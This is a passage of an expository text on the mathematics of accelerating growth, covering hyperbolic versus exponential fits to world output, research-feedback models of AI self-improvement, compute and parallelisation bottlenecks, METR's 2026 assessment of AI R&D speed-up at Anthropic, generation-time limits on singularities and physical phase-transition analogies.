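In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson instead fits world output since two million BC with three exponentials, which he identifies with hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times are 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. His model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors his model, because the model has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has at most three.

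If growth is hyperbolic, it speeds up gradually as output rises, so today's growth rate can be used to estimate how much time is left before the singularity. In Hanson's model, the growth rate is steady while one mode dominates and rises when another takes over, so today's rate can't be used to predict when the next change will come. Hanson instead estimates the next mode from the sizes of earlier jumps in the growth rate. If the next jump resembled them, output would come to double every one to three weeks, and the change would probably begin within a century. The estimate rests on at most three jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human economies.

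His model's predictions have had mixed success. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold. It also implied that the industrial mode would become dominant around 2020, with the economy's doubling time falling from about 15 years towards 6.3. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so recent growth has been slower than both models predict.

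The main obstacle to deciding between them with better statistics is the poor quality of the ancient data. Roodman uses uncertainty ranges of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Different sources for world population rarely disagree by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because their authors often copied or adjusted one another's figures.

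Kremer's table also has only nine data points from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and the first two are 5,000 years apart. A sudden switch to farming and a gradual one could look much the same in such data. Some of the oldest figures may be wrong. Hanson uses an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC, but Roodman recalculated it from the original author's figures for land area and population density and got 9.65 million.

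To check whether such errors matter, Roodman raised and lowered his output figures by amounts that were largest for the earliest dates. The exponent stayed between 1.49 and 1.62, and the median date between 2043 and 2050. The finding of long-run acceleration therefore holds even with large errors in the old data. But each test moved all the old figures in the same direction, so the tests can't show whether growth was smooth or came in steps.

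Kremer takes most of his population figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He thinks they pictured population rising after a major invention and then levelling off until the next. If that assumption influenced their estimates, the data would contain steps even if the true history was smooth. The record is good enough to reject a single exponential for the whole period, but probably not to choose between a hyperbola and a few exponentials in sequence.

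### What a predicted infinity means

Some growth theorists reject every model with r above 1, arguing that knowledge can't become infinite. They also reject values below 1, because knowledge would then have started from zero at a finite date in the past. This leaves only r = 1, which gives exact exponential growth. Sandberg objects that the argument requires a simplified model to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists still use it wherever it works.

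A more useful interpretation is that the singular date is the latest date by which some factor missing from the equation must become dominant, though this can happen much earlier. For population, that factor was the effect of income on family size, and growth began to slow 58 years before the singular date, after the hyperbola had fitted nearly two thousand years of data.

The singularity date is not enough to identify the omitted factor or to predict what will happen when that factor becomes dominant. Roodman considers several candidates. One is the time new ideas take to spread, which the equation treats as zero. Such delays would keep output finite but could still allow enormous growth. Another is that the economy may run out of something it needs. When Roodman added depletable natural resources to a simulated economy, output shot up and then collapsed to zero.

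Ord points out that a hyperbola could be accurate for only a short time and still describe a very large range of capabilities. In the running example, if the omitted factor takes over when A reaches 10, the hyperbola fails in year 9. If it takes over when A reaches 1,000, the hyperbola fails less than four days before year 10. The second failure comes only about a year later, but at a value of A that is 100 times as high.

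## When AI research feeds back into AI progress

AI research may contain a feedback loop like the one in Kremer's population model, because AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. The loop produces hyperbolic growth only if research effort grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described research with an equation that economists now apply to AI:

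dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so A doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.

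Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. The exponent λ measures the gain from more research effort. With λ at 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples, unless the workforce grows.

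A growing workforce can offset the rising difficulty. If the workforce grows by n% a year, A can keep growing at (λ/β) × n% a year. If λ/β is two thirds, a workforce growing by 15% a year sustains 10% annual growth in A. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to grow steadily.

Now suppose AI systems replace the human researchers. If C is the computing power available to run them, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, because more efficient algorithms allow the same chips to do more research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

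dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^r from the previous chapter, with growth exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic when λ > β, which means the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1. A 1% improvement in the algorithms then adds more than enough labour to offset the extra difficulty of the next improvement.

The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both, AI does all the research, computing power is constant, and A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year. The growth rate at each moment is in brackets.

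| Year | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (λ/β = 0.67) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (λ/β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (10%) | 1.0 (10%) |
| 10 | 2.5 (8.3%) | 3.1 (12.5%) |
| 25 | 7.6 (6.7%) | 32 (20%) |
| 45 | 25 (5.3%) | 100,000 (100%) |
| 50 | 32 (5%) | infinite |

In the left-hand column, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion might not happen if returns diminish quickly enough.

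The figure in the right-hand column is 50 years because growth starts slowly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, a growth rate of about 94% a year. If AI took over the research with progress already at that rate, and with the same λ and β, the singularity would be 5.3 years away.

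Doubling C or δ would bring the date closer but leave r unchanged, so extra computing power can't move a loop across the threshold in this model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number need not pass 1 at any particular level of capability, and higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without changing the number.

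### When AI does only part of the research

The substitution L = C × A assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks in which doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. Better AI then gets more research work out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Running more copies of the AI has a limited effect while people still have to do some of the tasks, so the loop also depends on how fast the human-only share shrinks.

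Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is today, when people and AI share the work. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of these two effects. Acceleration sustains itself if that product plus the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones (1 − β in Jones's equation) exceeds 1.

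They calculate that the loop crosses this line if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them suggests a gain of around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate the loop was still too weak in September 2026, but they also report that the gain per point has been rising.

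### A network of research sectors

Algorithms are only one input to AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of model to a network of sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, which can work on both chips and software. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

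A simplified two-sector case helps explain why a little automation outside software can matter. Suppose λ/β is 0.8 in software research, which AI does entirely. A lasting 1% increase in AI labour then supports a 0.8% increase in software efficiency, so the software loop alone fizzles out. Suppose also that λ/β is 5 in chip research, but AI does only 5% of that work. The same 1% increase in AI labour supports a 0.25% increase in chip efficiency (5% of 5).

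AI labour grows with both, so the original 1% increase leads to a further 1.05%, which is enough for explosive growth. If AI did only 2% of chip research, the further increase would be 0.9% and growth would slow. The economic loop could then raise this above 1% if the original increase in AI labour also raised output, and with it spending on chips, by more than 0.1%.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years.

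The six years start from a level of automation that the simulation assumes, so they are not a forecast for the years after 2026. The result also depends on the trends used for calibration remaining a good guide once AI does the research. In the two-sector example, lowering λ/β in chip research from 5 to 3 reduces the total to 0.95% and removes the explosion. A result near the threshold can therefore depend on research returns in a sector that AI has barely entered.

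### The computing-power bottleneck

Many economists and AI researchers doubt that labour is what limits AI progress. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a laboratory suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might be stuck waiting for experiments to run.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then rises tenfold while computing power stays the same. With σ at 0.5, total research effort rises only 1.8-fold, and even unlimited labour could at most double it. With σ at 1, effort rises 3.2-fold and can keep growing without limit as labour is added.

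Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what each case means for a loop in which only the software improves:

- If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still λ > β.
- If σ equals 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share of research effort. With equal shares, λ = 0.6 counts as 0.3, which is less than the β of 0.4, so the explosive case in the table above would slow down instead.
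- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as A rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI.

One estimate of σ uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms respond to such a change by using far more computing power per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute. The estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

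But frontier models also grew, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research needs experiments close to the size of the latest models. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet firms kept running them. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

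The two results come from the same 27 observations but differ on whether an explosion is possible. Neither is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, a ratio of 1 to 3 between research and training, and they applied it to every firm in every year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a firm can run never changed. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

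One reply to the objection is that better researchers can design experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a term for how well researchers extrapolate from small experiments to large models, which they hold constant. If AI surpassed people at this and kept improving, the same chips would yield more useful experiments and the bottleneck would ease.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over more tasks fast enough. Their economic loop also means computing power need not stay constant, because a richer economy can buy more chips. The loop gives weaker support to claims of a very fast explosion, because designing chips and building factories takes time.

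A real bottleneck may not limit progress until after a period of fast growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that a feedback loop can be strong enough to accelerate progress at one point and weaken later. They add that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growth in computing power, so the historical record gives little evidence about what labour could do without that growth.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

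METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) uses evidence from inside a leading AI company, rather than old spending data, to examine how much AI is speeding up research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

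Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for models it had not released. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from these records and did not ask to test the models itself. METR also learned when most Anthropic employees first had access to each model. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before its public release, or without ever being released.

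The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, data on public models alone could also fit a single jump at the Claude Mythos model, with no other change in pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

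The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes the later period look better by comparison.

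Based on all its evidence, most of the METR team concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It is uncertain how well this estimate applies to less clearly specified work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but staff described "signs of life".

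Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The stated aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the dispute about computing power, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

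If the published estimate is right, it shows a break in trend. But comparing two periods can't show whether the rate will keep rising, as hyperbolic growth requires, and it doesn't give separate estimates of λ and β.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if the pace of progress has doubled, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

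Capabilities grow through both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before for total progress to double. If algorithms supplied half the growth, they must improve three times as fast, and if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

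Algorithms in turn come from labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and that σ is 1, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so the contribution from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace. After several months, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed. This is different from giving each researcher a team of ten, because the members of a team have to coordinate.

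Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating that AI made them about 12 times faster on average. This agreement adds little support, since people can easily misjudge how much faster they work, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on METR's estimate of total progress. If algorithms supplied half of the original growth, Cotra's method turns a pace of 1.3 times the old one into a 2.6-fold labour speed-up, and a pace of 3 times into a 25-fold speed-up. The 1.4 figure for all developers gives a speed-up of about 3.2. These results don't yet allow for ideas getting harder to find.

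It depends even more on σ. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so no speed-up of researchers could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. METR attributes most of a doubling at Anthropic to AI labour. Either that attribution is partly wrong, or computing power is a looser bottleneck than σ = 0.5 implies, at least for now. Cotra's calculation assumes the attribution is correct, so it can't show which.

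Cotra then notes that if better AI keeps making researchers faster, and this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A tenfold speed-up today would not be enough, because each further gain in capability must also add enough research effort to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. This requirement is the λ/β condition again, with experiments included.

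### The AI Futures Project's revised forecasts

The assessment also surprised forecasters who already expected rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had published forecasts less than three months earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of reaching this pace by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

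They mainly forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

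They reach these dates by several methods. In the table, "research taste" means skill in choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Assumption that carries the result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues, without further acceleration |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own speed-up accurately |
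| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The trend continues up to nearly full automation |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the last |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Software improvements alone can cause a singularity |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | The model's structure is right, and so is the 1.7 |

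Most of these dates do not depend on hyperbolic growth. The straight-line extrapolation reaches 2027 without including any speedup from automation, so someone who doubts that λ is greater than β could still accept it. To dispute the 2027 date, they would have to question whether benchmark progress measures the skills that research needs, or whether the recent pace will last.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate. If Anthropic's benchmarks or its employees' reports overstate progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

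The February 2027 date is the most fragile result. Lifland and colleagues got it by running their existing model many times and discarding every run that did not reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. The remaining runs come from the extreme end of the model's original range of outcomes. Progress may really be near that extreme, but the model may also have the wrong form, or the measurement may be too high. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

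## How delays and limits change explosive growth

The growth equations so far assume that every gain in A speeds up further progress immediately. In practice, an improvement has to go through a training run, a chip factory or a software release before it can help produce the next one. Ord argues that these delays determine whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

### Feedback in rounds

When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume of the feedback rises in steps. The steps are so short that a continuous equation describes them well. In AI research a step can last months or years, so Ord replaces dA/dt = f(A) with

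Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where Aₙ is the capability after n rounds. The length of a round is the generation time, a term Ord takes from the study of populations and epidemics.

Suppose the hyperbolic growth in the running example happens in year-long rounds, each adding 0.1A² to A. In year 10, when the continuous version diverges, A is only 6.1. It then reaches 20 in year 12, about 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16. A still grows very fast, but it is finite at every date because there is only one round per year and each adds a finite amount. This holds for any other f, however steeply it rises.

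With a fixed generation time, doubling times can therefore shrink towards zero without leading to a singularity.

### The singularity theorem

A can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round. Ord proves that A has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total
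- the gains in A, added over all rounds, grow without limit.

A can grow past every finite level before a fixed date only if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total. If both conditions hold, every round ends by the date T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ..., and A passes every finite level before then.

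Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time if each round takes half as long as the one before, as the doublings do in hyperbolic growth. They can't if the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, because the total time then grows without limit. In that case capability never becomes infinite at a finite date, however large the gain from each round.

Ord gives two examples that show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, and there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, and there is a singularity after about 100 years. But if both start with A at 1, then after four rounds, or just over two years, A is a number with 620 digits in the first example and about 3 in the second. The theorem determines whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time, but it gives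 little information about how fast the curve climbs through the range that matters in practice.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ord illustrates the role of generation time with a simplified version of the model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In this model, each doubling of computing speed takes a fixed amount of research. Once AI does that research, every doubling also doubles the researchers' speed and halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

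The table adds a floor, a minimum length for each round. Computing speed starts at 1.

| Year | No floor | Floor of one month | Floor of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | – | 262,144 | 64 |
| 6 | – | 1.07 billion | 256 |

The three columns are identical until year 3.5. Either floor prevents the singularity, but speed still grows 4,096-fold a year under the one-month floor, compared with fourfold under the six-month floor.

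Solomonoff's own equations also include spending on machines, which enlarges the research community. Computing costs halve every four years when that community is the size of the human one. If annual spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, they reach it in under five. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and instead predicted at least a hundredfold growth over the 11 years.

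In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec modelled computers that produce the knowledge used to speed up computers. Growth is exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but there is a singularity if speed rises with the square of knowledge. The theorem explains the difference if each unit of knowledge counts as one round. In the first case, the nth round takes time proportional to 1/n, and the total time is infinite. In the second, it takes time proportional to 1/n², and the total is finite. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec found that the boundary between growth with and without a singularity lies only slightly above the first case, which agrees with the blow-up condition for continuous equations.

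### What sets the shortest round

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains many loops of very different lengths. An AI system can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and lets it use tools. But the gains from better scaffolds probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better methods for pretraining, the longest stage of training a model, take months to produce gains. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips, could take decades.

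Forecasters have examined training runs more closely than any other delay. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, starts with runs of about three months. When training becomes more efficient, developers can train an equally good model in less time instead of a better model in the same time. If software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, one more doubling can be used to halve the training time. The whole cycle then needs six doublings instead of five to become twice as fast, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

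That estimate assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter. If AI takes over the research suddenly, while runs still last 100 days, the delay is much greater. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If runs start at 30 days instead, it takes 10 months. The simulations with retraining reach infinity only because they set no minimum length for a run.

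More research effort can't fully compensate for a fixed delay. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a small extra gain in capability can grow at most R-fold in each delay period, where R is the reproduction number. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the gain can grow at most fourfold a year, however many chips or researchers a developer adds.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

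Jones's equation, the basis of the λ/β threshold, has no such limit. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast, so they finish a year's work in about nine hours. But if the work includes ten three-day experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, it takes at least a month.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell models progress as depending on the scarcer of two things: research inputs, such as researchers and chips, and "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Extra chips can run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid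 duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

The effect of automation depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the conventional result still holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

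This weakens a common way of estimating research returns from history. If algorithms improved by 30% a year while research effort grew by 20%, the usual estimate of λ/β is 1.5, which implies an explosion once AI does the research. But Trammell thinks researchers were usually scarcer in the past than ways to coordinate them, so an estimate of λ from that period could be far too high for a period when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold. If algorithms have instead improved more slowly than research effort has grown, Trammell's model still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs.

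Solomonoff expected the opposite effect. He thought doubling the size of one large machine should more than double its output, because its parts can exchange everything they know, while human scientists share ideas slowly, through speech and writing. Trammell accepts that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, but expects a large one-time jump, after which adding more of them would run into limits again. He still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and deadline, to see when extra agents stop helping.

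### One path with four phases

A floor on generation time limits how fast A can grow, and a ceiling limits its size. Ord combines the two limits into a path with four phases. The version here starts like the running example, with A at 1 and year-long rounds that each add 10%. From year 10, AI does a growing share of the research, and each round is 10% shorter than the last until rounds reach a floor of one month. The ceiling K is 1,000,000, and the logistic factor (1 − A/K) multiplies the gain in each round.

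| Phase | Years | Length of a round | Growth per year | A at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exponential | 0–10 | 1 year | 10% | 2.6 |
| Superexponential stretch | 10–18 | falls from 11 months to 1 | rises from 11% to about 200% | 23 |
| Faster exponential | 18–26 | 1 month | about 200% | 100,000 |
| Levelling off | from 26 | 1 month | falls towards zero | nears 1,000,000 |

Between years 10 and 18 the path is close to a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2.1. If rounds kept shrinking by 10%, A would become infinite in year 19. Because of the floor, A is only 55 by then. From year 18 the path is an S-curve, with its inflection point around year 27. A hyperbola and an S-curve can therefore both accurately describe the same technology, a few years apart.

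The faster exponential depends on each round adding the same percentage to A, an assumption Ord considers quite plausible. If each round added a fixed amount instead, A would rise in a straight line once rounds reached the floor. If ideas became harder to find too quickly for extra AI labour to compensate, the gains would shrink with each round and the two middle phases might barely be visible.

### The height of the ceiling

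Almost every measure of capability has a ceiling, apart from a few, such as the average time between errors, that can reach infinity without implying anything impossible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that software, chip technology and chip production will all level off eventually, so agreeing that a ceiling exists settles very little about explosive growth.

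In the example above, a ceiling of 10 would keep growth below 37% a year, so the faster exponential would never appear. A would reach 90% of that ceiling in year 19. With a ceiling of 1,000, A would reach 90% in year 23, and with a ceiling of 1,000,000, in year 29. Once rounds last a month, making the ceiling 1,000 times higher delays reaching 90% of it by only about six years.

A ceiling also does not determine how fast capability grows below it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares scenarios with the same ceiling and the same six-month delay. Capability takes 72 years to rise from 50% to 80% of the ceiling without feedback from AI to AI research, and less than six months with the strongest feedback. These settings were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so the durations are not forecasts.

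The level at which growth stops depends on what limits it. Ord's candidates include the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data and intelligence itself. Growth could stall long before it reaches the limits of intelligence because of some weakness in the AI system that started it, so two explosions could end at different levels. People who discuss intelligence explosions often assume instead that growth would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and that the resulting AI would be close to perfectly rational.

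### A tenfold speed-up without a singularity

Ord warns that ruling out a singularity does not make AI research safe or its pace manageable. Suppose that human researchers alone would move capability along a curve A(t), and that AI speeds this up to A(10t). The curve keeps its shape, and an exponential remains an exponential, but each year now brings a decade of progress. (This is a much larger change than the tenfold speed-up that Cotra estimates for Anthropic's researchers, which goes with only a doubling of overall progress.)

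In the four-phase example, the one-month minimum allows twelve rounds a year, so progress is twelve times as fast as it was with human researchers. The speed-up would stay below tenfold only if each round took more than about five weeks. A three-month minimum, the length of the training runs in Forethought's note, would limit the speed-up to fourfold.

Solomonoff imagined a scientific community 100 times as large as the human one, and compared its effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear power, lasers and computers in a single year. That comparison is too strong because there are limits on parallel work, but even with λ at 0.5, such a community would make progress ten times as fast.

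## Phase transitions, thresholds and tipping points

The λ/β condition is a threshold. If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of computing power, a loop slows down when λ/β is 0.99 and speeds up when it is 1.01. Physicists have studied thresholds like this for more than a century. Their models explain why a threshold exists and predict whether going back across it undoes the change.

### Jumps and continuous transitions

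When water boils at 100 °C and normal pressure, its density falls about 1,600-fold. Temperature is the control parameter, and density can serve as the order parameter. Physicists call this a first-order transition because the order parameter jumps from one value to another.

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a small magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat knocks the atoms out of line. Above about 770 °C the atoms point in all directions, but below it a majority point the same way. The order parameter is the size of this majority, called the magnetisation. The transition is continuous because the magnetisation rises from zero without a jump as the iron cools.

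Continuous transitions can still be very steep. In the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, each atom points either up or down and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. In the exact solution for a flat square grid, the magnetisation is 69% of its maximum only 1% below the critical temperature. Someone who took readings 1% apart could easily mistake this continuous change for a jump.

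A jump is also weak evidence of a new kind of state. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, points out that liquid water and steam differ greatly in density but not in kind. An experimenter can turn one into the other without a jump by raising the temperature and pressure far enough, then lowering them along a different route. Glasses and some other materials, by contrast, acquire new properties gradually as they cool. The claim that a change is abrupt and the claim that it is qualitatively new therefore need separate evidence.

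Strictly speaking, a sharp transition exists only in an infinitely large system. To calculate a magnet's properties, physicists add up a term for every possible arrangement of its atoms, and each term changes smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so a finite magnet has no exact jump or kink. A glass of water contains nearly 10^25 molecules, so many that its transitions look perfectly sharp. In a system with a thousand parts, the transition can be visibly gradual.

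### Percolation

Percolation models describe how separate pieces join into a connected whole. Take a large number of nodes and add links between random pairs, until each node has c links on average. Let S be the share of all nodes that belong to one giant connected cluster. A node is outside the cluster if none of its links leads there, which has probability e^(−cS). The share inside is therefore

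S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. When S is small, the right side is close to cS, so a second solution appears only if c is above 1. The giant cluster contains 18% of the nodes at c = 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2.

If c started at 0.5 and rose by 0.1 a year, there would be no giant cluster for the first five years, but by the end of the sixth it would contain 18% of the nodes. Links accumulate at a constant rate and the transition is continuous, but an observer who saw only S would see five years of no change followed by sudden growth.

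The transition is gradual in finite networks. At c = 1, the largest cluster already holds roughly a tenth of the nodes in a network of 1,000 and about 1% in a network of a million.

The nodes could represent partial skills and the links ways of combining them, so that a complex ability appears once enough skills connect. To use this as a model of AI capability, someone would first have to define what counts as a link and measure c.

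### Chain reactions

Suppose each event triggers m further events on average. One event leads to m events in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + ... = 1/(1 − m)

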